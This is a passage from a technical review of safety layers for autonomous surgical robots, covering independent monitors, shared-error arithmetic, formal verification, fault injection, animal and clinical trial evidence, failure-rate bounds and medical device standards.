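The second test used a rover that drove along a corridor with a laser scanner. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of it, the rover triggered a stop within its 100-millisecond cycle. In a simulated attack that doubled the network's maximum speed, the safety software slowed the rover near the walls, and the rover completed the course. Both virtual machines on the rover ran Linux, which is less predictable than the real-time operating system on the pendulum. The evidence that the rover meets its deadline comes from 3,000 measured runs.

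The rover's network and its monitor used distances from the same laser scanner, so if the scanner had missed the box, both would have missed it. Nesti and colleagues exclude sensor faults from their work. Similarly, if a surgical filter gets the vessel's position from the policy's image model, an error in that position will affect both the filter and the policy, however well a hypervisor separates their software.

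### Prism, a proposal for an independent check

A check with its own sensors would remove part of this shared risk. ELISA Project's *Building Vendor-Neutral and Deterministic Medical Robotics* (2026) describes Prism, a design that Lilinoe Harbottle of San José State University presented at a conference in May 2026. In Prism, an observer program on a reserved processor core receives raw sensor data directly and compares the instrument's calculated position with its intended one. If the main controller reports that the instrument is on its path but the observer finds it has drifted several millimetres, the observer sets the motor speeds to zero.

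Prism also keeps a signed record of each movement, which Harbottle calls a "safety receipt". It includes the measured motion, the time and the identity of the hardware. Open software and such records would let outsiders examine both the check and what it did, which is difficult with a closed commercial system.

Prism is still a proposal, with no published trials. In the example from the talk, the robot halted in less than a millisecond, but one example does not establish the longest response time. A reserved core also shares its chip and power supply with the other cores. The observer needs independent sensors, because it would not detect a faulty joint sensor if its own data came from that sensor.

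Like the physical-model monitors described earlier, Prism's comparison of positions cannot detect a bad plan that the arm follows accurately. Prism also includes a safety envelope that could block a movement into a vessel, but only if it had the vessel's correct position.

### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose, for illustration, that the policy issues an unsafe command in one of 100 operations and the safety layer misses one in 1,000 of these commands. If the two kinds of failure are independent, an unsafe command reaches the motors in

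1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1/100,000

of operations.

Now suppose that 10% of the unsafe commands come from an image error that the layer shares. The image model has put the vessel in the wrong place, so the layer misses all of these commands. It still misses only one in 1,000 of the others:

| Source of the unsafe command | Calculation | Share of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Shared image error | 0.01 × 0.1 × 1 | 0.001 |
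| Anything else | 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.001 | 0.000009 |
| Total | | 0.001009 |

The total is about one in 1,000, or 100 times the risk with independent failures. More than 99% of it comes from the shared error, so a better filter barely helps. The next table shows the risk per operation for two filters:

| Share of unsafe commands that come from a shared error | Filter misses 1 in 1,000 of the rest | Filter misses 1 in 1,000,000 of the rest |
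|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| 0.1% | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 9,100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 990 | 1 in 1,000 |

In the bottom row, a filter that is 1,000 times better reduces the risk by only about 1%. A separate ultrasound check that caught 90% of the image errors would reduce the risk to about one in 9,200. Once the filter is reasonably good, a team should focus on finding shared errors.

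But nobody knows the 10% in advance. The policy and the layer may fail in the same cases even if they share no component. For example, blood on the lens could lead the policy to choose a bad movement and also prevent a separate camera-based check from detecting the vessel.

### Pairing a complex channel with a simple one

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes a case in which multiplication is justified. The work grew out of the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, which has two systems that can shut down the reactor. One contains about 100,000 lines of software, and nobody could plausibly claim it was fault-free. The other is hard-wired and much simpler.

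They call the complex system channel A and the simple one channel B. In a surgical robot, A would be the policy and B the safety layer. Channel A has a probability *p*<sub>A</sub> of failing when the system needs it. For B, they use a different quantity: *p*<sub>B</sub> is the probability that it contains any fault that could ever make it fail dangerously. The argument has three steps:

1. The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it contains a fault.
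2. Assume the worst, that a faulty B fails every time A does. The system's failure probability is then at most the probability that A fails and B is faulty.
3. Whether B contains a fault does not change from one operation to the next, so it gives no information about whether A will fail in this one. The probability is therefore at most *p*<sub>A</sub> × *p*<sub>B</sub>.

With two ordinary failure rates, the third step would not work, because the same difficult operation can defeat both channels.

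If the policy fails in one of 100 operations and the layer has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a dangerous fault, the limit is again one in 100,000, but the evidence for it is different. Confidence that B has no faults comes mainly from its simplicity, from proofs and from thorough analysis. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of *p*<sub>B</sub> between one in 100 and one in 10,000 credible.

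The result is attractive for learned policies because *p*<sub>B</sub> does not depend on the policy. If new lighting made the policy fail in every operation, *p*<sub>A</sub> would rise to one, but the limit would still be one in 1,000.

The argument has several conditions:

- B must be simple enough for a claim of perfection to be plausible. If a single test or analysis finds a dangerous fault in the finished channel, the claim is lost and the team has to replace the channel.
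- Either channel must be able to make the system safe by itself. A reactor can shut down, but a robot that is holding a bleeding vessel closed needs a suitable fallback.
- The value of *p*<sub>A</sub> must come from tests that represent real use.
- The team must account separately for anything that could defeat both channels, including shared sensors and wrong requirements.

To cover the last condition, Littlewood and Rushby add a term *C* for common causes, so the limit becomes approximately *C* + *p*<sub>A</sub> × *p*<sub>B</sub>. In their example, *C* is one in 100,000, *p*<sub>A</sub> is one in 1,000 and *p*<sub>B</sub> is one in 100. The limit is then about two in 100,000, and half of that comes from common causes. In the surgical example, the shared image error alone makes *C* about one in 1,000, which is 100 times *p*<sub>A</sub> × *p*<sub>B</sub>.

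These probabilities are partly expert judgements, and these may not be independent either. If the policy does badly in tests, an assessor may start to doubt that the developers understood the requirements for the safety layer. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues return to this problem in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand* and extend the argument to a "quasi-perfect" channel.

One way to handle the uncertainty is to multiply the claimed bounds and add the doubts about each. If an assessor is 95% sure that *p*<sub>A</sub> is below one in 10,000 and 90% sure that *p*<sub>B</sub> is too, the assessor can be at least 85% sure that the product is below one in 100 million, before any allowance for common causes.

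### When a correct monitor makes things worse

A monitor can work as designed and still do harm if its designers chose the wrong trigger condition. Littlewood and Rushby describe an American Airlines flight in May 1997 on which the instrument displays went blank while the pilots were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor had triggered a reset because it treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as implausible readings from faulty electronics, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. A surgical monitor could make a similar mistake if it treated a patient's sudden movement as a tracking fault and locked the arm.

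Designers can also give up independence while trying to avoid false alarms. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored that device's alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably did this to avoid false alarms. A surgical team would create the same weakness if it silenced an independent position check whenever the main tracker reported no fault.

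### Proving that a boundary holds

Formal verification can support a claim that software has no dangerous faults. Engineers write a mathematical model of the software and the machine, state a property, and prove that it holds for every possible input.

In *Certifying the Safe Design of a Virtual Fixture Control Algorithm* (2013), Kouskoulas, Renshaw and colleagues applied this method to a research robot for surgery at the base of the skull. The surgeon and the robot hold the tool together, and the robot enforces a virtual fixture made of flat boundaries. It slows the tool near a boundary and is meant to stop it at the boundary. Researchers had already tested the robot extensively, including on cadavers, according to Carnegie Mellon University (2013).

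The team wanted to prove that if the tool tip starts in the permitted region, it stays there at every moment, for any number of boundaries and any movement by the surgeon. They first modeled a robot that reacts instantly and proved that a single boundary was safe. But the real software could take up to 18.2 milliseconds to react. With this delay in the model, a fast tool could cross the whole slow zone before the robot responded, so the team redesigned the algorithm to predict the tool's movement over the next cycle.

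The proof then failed for corners where two boundaries meet at an acute angle. The algorithm handled one boundary at a time and removed the part of the velocity that pointed into it, so the correction for one boundary could push the tool through the other.

A calculation with illustrative numbers shows how. Suppose boundaries A and B meet at 60 degrees and the tip is in the corner. The surgeon pushes it at 10 mm/s along A and into B:

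1. The algorithm checks A and changes nothing, because the tip is moving parallel to it.
2. It checks B and removes the 8.7 mm/s that points into B.
3. This changes the direction of movement, and the tip now goes through A at 4.3 mm/s.

Checking B first does not help, because the tip then goes through B at 2.2 mm/s. The designers had noticed that the calculation was irregular at acute angles, but did not know what effect this would have in practice. The quadratic program described earlier avoids this flaw by applying all the limits at once.

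Kouskoulas and colleagues repaired the algorithm by multiplying the whole velocity by a number between zero and one. This slows the tool without changing its direction, so protecting one boundary cannot push the tool through another. For example, a tip that is 0.2 mm from a boundary and approaching at a steady 20 mm/s would travel 0.36 mm in 18.2 milliseconds. Multiplying its velocity by 0.55 makes it just reach the boundary in that time. The disadvantage is that this also slows any sideways movement.

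The final proof covers any number of flat boundaries at any angle in three dimensions. It has 140 main cases and 156,024 steps, and a laptop took 70 minutes to check it. KIT's *Provable Safety in Medical Robotics* reports that two errors were found in this robot and that conventional testing and validation had missed both.

### From the proved model to the running code

The proof applies to a model of the algorithm, and the real robot can differ from it in several ways:

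- The model uses a fixed relationship between the surgeon's force and the tool's speed, whereas the real robot uses a more complicated one.
- The surgeon's force changes at a constant rate within each cycle.
- The motors follow the commanded velocity exactly, and the robot knows exactly where the tip is.
- Every calculation is exact, whereas a computer rounds its results.

The code may also fail to match the algorithm. A programmer could reverse a sign or use an old position, and the proof would still be correct. Timing errors between tasks are another danger. *Therac-25 software development and design* explains that several of the machine's tasks could share memory without proper coordination, and that the resulting errors played an important part in the accidents.

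Separate proofs can cover some of these problems. *Towards Zero Defect Surgical Robot Systems* lists the proof for the skull-base robot alongside another for code that passes data between tasks in a surgical robotics library. The second proof guarantees that the data arrive fresh and uncorrupted. Even together, the two proofs do not cover every line of the robot's software.

A team can narrow the gap between the model and the code by running both on the same inputs and investigating any difference. It can also check the proof's assumptions while the robot is running. If a cycle takes longer than 18.2 milliseconds, or the tool moves faster than commanded, the guarantee no longer applies and the robot should switch to its fallback.

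### Breaking the robot on purpose

Fault injection deliberately introduces errors to see whether the safety mechanisms respond. Unlike a proof about a model, it tests the real code and hardware. Alemzadeh and colleagues chose faults for the RAVEN II from their hazard analysis and injected them while the robot replayed a recorded surgical movement.

The researchers ran 2,146 fault injections, covering 45 scenarios and 25 places in the software. Most either had no visible effect, often because the false value was within the normal range, or crashed the system before it recorded the result. They studied selected scenarios more closely in 368 injections and recorded those results by hand.

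These tests exposed several gaps:

- Nothing monitored the robot during start-up. When the team inserted false motor speeds of zero, an instrument moved too far and hit the floor of the surgical field.
- No hardware checked the motor commands. When the team corrupted commands on their way to the motor controllers, the arms jumped and cables broke.
- Nothing monitored the USB boards that connected the software to the hardware. Communication faults left the robot unresponsive in many scenarios.
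- The safety processor received no feedback from the motors or brakes, so it could not tell whether they had responded. The original specification had required this feedback, but the robot did not have it.

Other mechanisms worked well. The robot could not move until someone pressed a start button, and the brakes engaged when the watchdog signal stopped. The software also checked the state of the safety processor every millisecond.

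One version of the testing tool briefly paused the software to insert each fault. The pauses made the control program miss its one-millisecond deadline, which shook the instruments. The team therefore had to build faults into that program in advance. Otherwise, they could have blamed the robot for movements the test had caused.

### What a good test campaign covers

For the instrument that works near a vessel, a test campaign should vary at least six things:

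- **Place:** Insert faults both before and after each check. A filter cannot correct a command that changes after leaving it.
- **Type:** Use missing, late, frozen and impossible values, as well as values that look normal but are wrong. Shifting the no-go zone by 3 mm would test whether any other check notices.
- **Duration:** Include single, repeated and permanent faults. Restarting the RAVEN II could clear temporary faults, but not permanent ones.
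- **Stage of the task:** Test during start-up, in open space, with the needle inside tissue and during a handover to the surgeon.
- **The safety layer:** Crash the filter, cut off the watchdog signal and disable a brake.
- **The policy:** Replace it with a program that drives the tip towards the vessel at full speed. If the layer really does not depend on the policy, the tip should still stay out of the zone.

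In each fault test, the team should measure how long the robot takes to respond, how far the tip travels and how much force it applies, and check whether the fallback suits the situation. In the earlier example, the tip had to stop within 3 mm, including any travel during a 50-millisecond delay. A test fails if the tip travels 5 mm, even if the alarm sounds on time. The team also needs to run tests without faults to find out how often the layer interrupts normal work.

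The recorder should be on a separate computer so that it survives if the robot crashes. Automatic records also prevent some human errors. During the Therac-25 repairs, an FDA reviewer noticed that AECL's test results appeared to show that a software fix did not work. AECL said that a technician had filled in the form incorrectly, and agreed to repeat the tests.

The team chooses the faults, so the share that the layer catches in testing does not measure its detection rate in use. The RAVEN II's safety mechanism caught nine of 23 scenarios, but it would not necessarily catch 39% of such faults in an operating room. A campaign like this cannot supply the one in 1,000 used in the earlier arithmetic unless the faults occur in the same proportions as in real operations. A missed fault still identifies a specific weakness and rules out any claim that the layer is perfect.

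## What trials and clinical use have shown

There is the least evidence for the robots that most need a safety layer. Nordqvist cites a May 2026 urology review that found advanced demonstrations of autonomous soft-tissue surgery were still limited to removed organs and animals. The robots with a clinical track record either follow a fixed plan, as bone-cutting robots do, or have a much simpler job, such as drawing blood.

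### Gallbladder steps on removed organs

SRT-H, the gallbladder system described earlier, carries out the clipping and cutting stage of the operation. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *SRT-H* that it succeeded on eight pig organs that were not used in its training. Both of its main parts are learned. Every three seconds, a planner processes recent camera images and issues an instruction in words, such as "place the second clip on the left tube". A second network turns the instruction into about two seconds of movement. If the planner detects a mistake, it issues a correction instead, such as "move the right gripper away".

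*ImitateCholec* describes the training data, which contain more than 18,000 demonstrations from 34 procedures on removed organs. To record some of them, the team deliberately put the robot in a bad position and then showed it how to recover.

A video on the *SRT-H* project page (2025) shows the clip applier heading for both tubes at once until the planner redirects it to one. No limit on position, speed or force would catch that mistake. But the planner can also be wrong. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, it chose the right next step 97% of the time and correctly judged whether a correction was needed 95% of the time, but it picked the right correction, out of 18 types, only 70% of the time.

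A wrong correction matters little if the planner can fix it three seconds later, unless the robot has already cut something. A tip moving at 10 mm/s travels 30 mm in that time. The project page does not describe a no-go zone, safety filter or separate monitor that would act sooner. People loaded clips and changed tools while the robot paused, but the team reports that nobody intervened in the surgical steps.

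A removed organ doesn't bleed or move with the patient's breathing. The team added red dye to imitate blood, and the policy still performed well. In a preliminary comparison with an expert surgeon, SRT-H moved more smoothly but took about 41% longer. For that comparison, the team altered the instruments to make the motions without clipping or cutting, so the surgeon could work on the same tissue afterwards.

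Removing a whole tumour is at an earlier stage. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026) traces the work back to 2016, when a dVRK removed rubber tumours from silicone pads. It counts only three studies in which a robot removed a complete tumour mass, and none of them dealt with imaging while the tissue deformed and the instruments blocked the view. A no-go zone would be hardest to keep in the right place under those conditions.

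### From removed organs to live animals

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) has sutured bowel in live pigs, but engineers wrote most of its behaviour by hand. It followed fluorescent markers on the tissue, planned the stitches from a 3D image, and moved through a fixed sequence of states. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* describes a test in four pigs in which STAR placed its stitches more consistently than expert surgeons did.

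STAR's stitches were consistent, but it placed only about 66% of them correctly on the first attempt in live-animal tests, according to *Artificial intelligence in improving the outcome of surgical treatment in colorectal cancer*. A robot that misplaces a third of its stitches at first can still produce a good join if the system or a person detects the errors and the stitches are redone. STAR's results are therefore evidence for careful engineering and supervision, but provide little evidence of how a learned policy would behave.

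In 2025, a team at the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) tested a learned policy in a live animal. The policy was trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator and ran on a real robot without retraining, while learned vision models interpreted the camera image. CUHK (2025) reports that the system pulled tissue aside, picked up gauze and clipped a blood vessel. The live test used one pig of about 30 kg, according to MedTech Spectrum. CUHK's announcement doesn't give the number of attempts, so the test shows that the tasks are possible but not how often they would go wrong. The announcement also doesn't describe any separate limits on the robot's movements.

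*An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* covers whole operations, but its robot had a less dangerous job, controlling only the camera while surgeons removed kidneys from live pigs. A learned network identifies the stage of the operation, the instruments and the tissue, and an explicit set of decision rules then chooses how to move the camera. Each movement can therefore be traced to something the network recognised, but the recognition can still be wrong. When blood or smoke covered the view, the network sometimes classified a pause as ongoing surgery. The surgeons could take over the camera, and they did so four times in one procedure and never in another.

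### Electrosurgery in live rabbits

The animal test closest to a real operation dates from September 2026. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) had a learned policy perform appendectomies on live rabbits, including the final electrosurgical cut. To their knowledge, no learned policy had used electrosurgery in a living animal before. They trained the policy on 849 recordings of surgery with hand-held instruments on four rabbits, then tested it on four others.

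This system had several fixed limits:

- **Joints:** A governor stops an arm when it reaches its joint limits.
- **Entry point:** The run ends if the instrument's shaft strays more than 5 mm from the point where it passes through the abdominal wall.
- **Speed:** The controller allows at most 50 mm/s. Movements in the recordings reached about 110 mm/s, so the team ran the policy at five steps a second, although it had learned at ten.
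- **Electric current:** The policy's output must pass a threshold and must request current twice in a row. The cutting instrument's jaws must be closed, the system must be armed, and an operator's interlock must permit the cut.

A surgeon also supervised each run and could take control at any moment. The results were:

| | Rabbit 1 | Rabbit 2 | Rabbit 3 | Rabbit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy completed the appendectomy | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
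| Time under policy control | 34.2 s | 16.8 s | 14.7 s | None |
| Time with current on | 4.6 s | 3.0 s | 3.2 s | None |
| Largest error at the entry point | 0.20 mm | 0.21 mm | 0.84 mm | None |

In the fourth rabbit, one arm was in an awkward configuration at the handover, and the governor stopped it before the policy could act. The surgeon finished by hand. All four animals survived the week of observation, and the team found no gross abnormality.

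The fourth case is a rare example of a deterministic limit stopping a learned system in a live animal, with a surgeon as the fallback. However, the governor was responding to the arm's starting position, not to a bad command from the policy. The 5 mm limit was exceeded that day only when people were operating the robot by remote control. The test therefore shows that the policy stayed well inside the limit, but not how well the limit would contain a policy whose commands exceeded it.

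None of these limits depends on where the bowel or the blood vessels are, so closed jaws can still hold the wrong tissue. The surgeon guarded against this by pressing a key to switch the policy from grasping to lifting and from lifting to cutting. A learned predictor was supposed to time these switches, but its predictions matched the surgeon's at only 24.6% of control steps, about the same as random guessing among the four phases.

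The simulator results give another reason for caution. Before the animal tests, Yee and colleagues compared 31 policy designs and counted a violation when the shaft strayed more than 10 mm from the entry point. The design they chose had violations in three of 16 runs (95% interval for the true rate: 7% to 43%). A more cautious design had a violation in only one of 16, but it completed the full approach to the tissue in 44% of runs, compared with 81% for the chosen design. The chosen design then had no violations in about 18 minutes of work on a rabbit cadaver. That is encouraging, but a team testing such a policy in an animal clearly needs a working stop.

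A policy whose predicted movements closely match recorded ones can still be unsafe, though developers often judge policies by this match. In the same comparison, as Yee and colleagues let more of the image model adapt during training, the prediction error fell steadily from 0.152 to 0.142, while the share of runs with violations rose from 6% to 69%, so the policy with the lowest error also had violations in the most runs.

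### Boundaries in bone surgery

Bone-cutting robots have the longest clinical record of fixed position limits, though their control is mostly not learned. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* dates the beginning of autonomous surgery to PROBOT, a robot that removed prostate tissue in 1991. The AquaBeam now does a similar job.

Although the record is long, the cadaver studies and Australian incident reports discussed earlier don't show how often a boundary prevents an injury in patients.

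Trials that compare robotic with conventional knee replacement can't show what effect the boundary has, because they change several things at once. The robotic group gets a different planning method, a tracker on the bone, an arm that holds the saw in line, and the boundary. If the implants end up better aligned, the plan and the arm may account for all of the improvement.

Such trials are also too small to show whether a boundary prevents the injuries it is meant to prevent. Suppose that, without a boundary, the saw would damage an artery in one of every 5,000 knees. In a trial with 300 patients in each group, the expected number of these injuries in the group without the boundary would be 0.06. There would most likely be none in either group, whether or not the boundary worked.

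Clinical use has shown that surgeons can work with a fixed limit in routine operations on bone. That experience doesn't transfer directly to soft tissue, where a boundary is much harder to keep in the right place.

### Robots that draw blood

Blood-drawing robots are the best clinical example of a machine that interprets an image and then puts a needle into a person. The anatomy is simple, the harm from a mistake is usually small, and studies can enroll thousands of patients.

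Wang, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical application of a fully automated blood collection robot*, studied MagicNurse at a hospital in Shanghai. The robot finds veins with an image model trained on a large database of near-infrared and visible-light images. It succeeded in 94.3% of 5,966 attempted punctures. Some of the researchers worked for the manufacturer, and every patient had volunteered to use the robot.

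In August 2026 the FDA authorised the Aletta, made by the Dutch company Vitestro, as the first standalone robot that can draw blood without hands-on help. The announcement describes the robot's protective measures but not which parts of its software are learned. If the robot finds no suitable vein, it doesn't attempt the draw. If the patient moves too much, the needle detaches automatically. Other sensors can pause the procedure and alert the supervisor, who may oversee up to three machines.

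The Aletta also checks its target in two ways. Ultrasound images show a vessel's depth, width and direction, and Doppler ultrasound measures blood flow, which helps tell a vein from an artery. Vitestro's chief medical officer, Luuk Giesen, explains the combination in Clinical Chemistry Podcast's *Performance, safety, and patient experience of an autonomous robotic phlebotomy device* (2026). Because Doppler measures flow rather than shape, it could catch an artery that looks like a vein. Some faults could still affect both checks, since both use ultrasound.

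The main published evidence for the Aletta is a trial called ADOPT, which took place at three Dutch outpatient departments in 2025. The figures come from epocrates' *First autonomous blood draw robot authorized by FDA* (2026). The table sets them beside MagicNurse's:

| | MagicNurse | Aletta |
|---|---|---|
| Patients the robot assessed | 6,016 | 1,743 |
| Patients the robot did not puncture | 50 (0.8%) | 110 (6.3%) |
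| Punctures | 5,966 | 1,633 |
| Success per patient punctured | 94.3% | 94.5% |
| Success per patient assessed | 93.6% | 88.5% |

The similar success rates don't mean the robots are equally good. Staff in Shanghai had already excluded 164 people with tattoos or scars, and the two studies defined success differently. Wang and colleagues required full, unclotted samples from a single collection, while the Aletta's figure is for success on the first needle stick.

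The last two rows matter more for the design of a safety layer. Refusing doubtful cases is often right and raises the success rate among the rest, but the refused patients still need their blood drawn. A study should report both figures, as epocrates does for the Aletta.

Refusals also complicate the comparison with people. In patients who said their veins were difficult, the Aletta succeeded on 92.7% of first attempts, whereas manual success in such patients is typically 75% to 85%. But the Aletta's rate excludes patients in whom it found no vein, and a nurse or phlebotomist would still have to try those patients. If the Aletta had found no vein in 8% of this group, its success across the whole group would have been about 85%, the top of the manual range. ADOPT also had no comparison group and was funded by industry. The clinical data that the FDA reviewed had not been published when epocrates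 wrote its summary.

Adverse events, all mild, occurred in 0.6% of draws and included fainting-type reactions and small bruises, according to The Pathologist's *Robotic Phlebotomy Rivals Human Care* (2026). Wang and colleagues measured success, pain, speed and sample quality, but complications were not among their planned outcomes. Most of their volunteers found the robot less painful than a person or about the same. The robot took about 205 seconds to fill four tubes, compared with 52 seconds by hand.

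*Advancing healthcare through mobile collaboration* reports that an earlier research robot by Leipheimer and colleagues succeeded in 87% of patients with difficult veins and 97% of others.

Blood-drawing robots have a fallback that is nearly always safe, which surgical robots often lack. Once the needle is out and there is some pressure on the arm, the patient can wait for a person. This is probably why one supervisor can look after three machines. The blood-drawing results therefore don't justify the same ratio in surgery.

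### How much a record without failures can show

A record with no failures doesn't mean that the failure rate is zero. If a robot fails in a fraction *p* of operations, and the operations are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest failure rate that the record leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

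For more than about 30 operations, this is close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The table applies the exact formula:

| Test | What would count as a failure | Failures | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabbit appendectomies in which the policy took control | Policy does not finish | 0 of 3 | 63% |
| SRT-H on removed gallbladders | Policy does not finish | 0 of 8 | 31% |
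| SSP filter on a real dVRK | Tip enters the no-go zone | 0 of 10 | 26% |
| SSP filter, one simulated task with the DEX policy | Tip enters the no-go zone | 0 of 60 | 4.9% |
| Aletta blood draws in ADOPT | Adverse event that is more than mild | 0 of 1,633 | 0.18% |

Counting the fourth rabbit as a failure would raise the first figure to 75%. Even the Aletta's bound, about one in 550, falls short of one in 1,000. Showing that lower rate would take about 3,000 operations with no failures, or about 4,700 with one.

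A target of one serious failure in 1,000 operations is not too strict. Surgeons in the United States remove about 700,000 gallbladders a year, according to the SRT-H project page. If robots did all of these operations and failed seriously in one of every 1,000, they would injure about 700 people a year.

Counting tasks instead of organs does not give a better bound on the failure rate for a whole procedure. SRT-H completed 17 tasks on each of eight organs, or 136 tasks without a failure, which gives an upper bound of 2.2% on the failure rate per task. But a patient needs all 17 tasks to go well. If 2.2% of tasks failed, at least one would fail in 31% of procedures, the same bound that counting the eight organs gives.

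The rabbit study's log holds 108 readings taken while the current was on, and the jaws were closed in every one. The readings came from three cuts lasting a few seconds each, so they are much closer to three independent observations than to 108. The underlying rate of open-jaw readings could therefore be above 2.7%, which would be unlikely if all 108 were independent.

Supervision also affects how trial results can be interpreted. If a surgeon steps in just before the tip reaches a vessel, the operation may be recorded as a success. The result then reflects the combined performance of the robot and that surgeon, and the bound on the injury rate would not hold if one surgeon had to watch three robots. A useful report therefore gives the number of takeovers as well as injuries. The pig camera study reported both, so readers can tell that one procedure went less smoothly than the other.

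The bound also holds only for conditions like those in the test, and the ADOPT trial took place entirely in the Netherlands. In the podcast, Giesen argues that the Aletta's good results in older and obese patients suggest it would do about as well elsewhere. This inference from subgroups is plausible for drawing blood, but the trial did not measure the device's performance in other countries.

A safety layer could reduce the number of operations needed to support a safety claim, by the reasoning that Littlewood and Rushby apply to paired channels. Suppose a policy has completed only eight clean runs, so its failure rate could be as high as 31%, and an assessor accepts a one in 1,000 chance that a very simple safety layer contains any dangerous fault. The chance that both fail together is then at most 0.31 × 0.001, or about one in 3,200, before allowing for common causes. No practical number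 of trials on removed organs would support a claim like that, although it covers only the hazards that the layer can prevent.

### Measuring the effect of the safety layer itself

None of the clinical studies above compared the same robot with its safety layer switched on and off, so their results reflect the combined effect of the robot, software, patient selection and supervisor. The Aletta's low rate of harm could be due largely to the detaching needle, or to patients seldom moving.

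Laboratory studies, including Connolly and colleagues' breast-tumour test and Ho and colleagues' needle test, have compared the same device with and without its limits. On the real dVRK, Hu and colleagues recorded violations in all ten trials without their filter and in none of the ten with it. If the filter made no difference, a split this clean would occur by chance about once in 92,000 experiments. Ten trials each way are therefore plenty to show that the filter works, but far too few to show that it works 99.9% of the time.

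The closest to such a comparison in patients is an unplanned one between the Therac-20, which had hardware interlocks, and the Therac-25, which relied on software instead.

A trial that used injuries as its outcome would have to be very large. If a safety layer cut the rate of a serious injury from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, a trial would need more than 10,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Researchers would also have to switch off a protective measure for half the patients, which few ethics committees would allow.

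A trial could be smaller if it counted boundary crossings instead of injuries. If the safety layer cut crossings from one in 100 operations to one in 1,000, about 1,060 operations in each group would be enough to detect the difference. But a crossing may be harmless, particularly if the zone has a wide margin, so the trial would measure whether the layer keeps the robot within the limit rather than whether patients benefit.

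The most practical approach is probably to leave the layer on for everyone and record each command before and after the filter changes it. Engineers could then replay the unfiltered commands in a simulator to estimate how often the tip would have reached the vessel. The estimate would be rough, because the policy or the surgeon might have corrected the error a moment later. But this approach puts nobody at extra risk, and it would capture safety layers' successes, which incident databases leave out.

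## What regulators and standards require

A regulator authorises a whole device for a stated use, so a manufacturer can't get approval for a safety layer by itself. For the robot that picks up a needle near a blood vessel, the manufacturer would have to show that the robot can do the job and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risks. A safety layer helps with risks that can be written as limits, but it provides no evidence that the robot can pick up the needle.

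### Which standard covers which part

Manufacturers usually follow published standards because regulators accept them as a way to meet general legal requirements. Standards are revised over time, and the FDA keeps a public database of the editions it recognises.

| Standard and edition | Subject | Monitors and fallback states |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 14971 (2019) | Risk management for any medical device | Count as protective measures, but the standard prescribes none |
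| IEC 62304 (2006, amended 2015) | Life cycle of medical software | Can reduce the demands on other software if they are independent of it |
| IEC 80601-2-77 (2019, amended 2023) | Basic safety of surgical robots | Focus on physical and operational safety, not on a policy's decisions |
| IEC 60601-1-10 (edition 1.2, 2020) | Automatic control of a patient's physiology | Covers fallback modes, alarms and data logs directly |
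| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) | AI in safety functions, in any industry | Describes supervisors and switching, but contains no requirements |

Under ISO 14971, a manufacturer should first try to design a hazard out, then add protective measures, and rely on warnings and training last. A motor too weak to tear tissue is safe by design, while a safety filter is a protective measure. The manufacturer must then check that each measure works and creates no new hazard, such as an arm that freezes with a needle in the tissue. The standard sets no acceptable injury rate, so each company must choose and defend its own criteria for residual risk, the risk that remains after all protective measures.

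IEC 62304 sorts software into three classes by the worst injury it could contribute to, and manufacturers have to assume that the software will fail. Protection outside the software system, such as a hardware stop or an independent software system, can lower the class, but a filter inside the same system as the policy cannot. The safety layer's own software will often belong in the top class, because its failure could allow a serious injury. That class requires the most documentation, which is much easier to produce for a small filter than for a large network.

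ISO/IEC TR 5469 comes closest to covering safety layers around AI components. It describes a supervisor that keeps an AI system within safe limits, and a switch to a simpler system when the AI becomes unreliable. But it is a technical report and contains no requirements, so a company can't claim to comply with it. ISO and IEC have been preparing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, that is meant to contain requirements.

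### The closest existing guidance

The most detailed US advice on fallbacks and limits concerns devices such as insulin pumps and ventilators, which measure something in the patient and adjust treatment automatically. The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) doesn't cover a robot arm that moves a needle, and it isn't binding. Most of its recommendations carry over easily, though:

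| FDA recommendation for closed-loop devices | A surgical equivalent |
|---|---|
| Limit the dose, the total over time and the rate of change | Limit force, energy delivered and sudden changes in speed |
| Define when automatic control may start and end | Start the policy only after a registration check |
| Let the user take over safely during a fallback | Leave the surgeon able to move or detach a frozen arm |
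| Allow for the user's reaction time | Hold the tissue safely for as long as the slowest plausible takeover |
| Log mode switches and clinicians' interventions | Record every filter correction and every takeover |

In one of the FDA's examples, a machine delivers oxygen and anaesthetic gas, and its controller should never let the oxygen fall below 21%. This rule puts a fixed limit on the output of a more complicated controller. In another example, a drug pump that loses its sensor can continue at a preset rate while it alerts the user, since stopping the drug could also be harmful.

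The FDA also expects manufacturers to test the fallbacks and to verify that users can perform the actions each fallback requires. A manufacturer that relies on the surgeon as a fallback would therefore need evidence such as takeover times from simulated emergencies.

The guidance gives no specific recommendations on machine learning, but it asks manufacturers to describe the model, the training process and the data, and to discuss their test plans with the agency before applying. In the slide presentation *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices*, FDA official Agler (2026) says that written feedback on such a plan takes up to 70 days.

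### The FDA's draft for surgical robots

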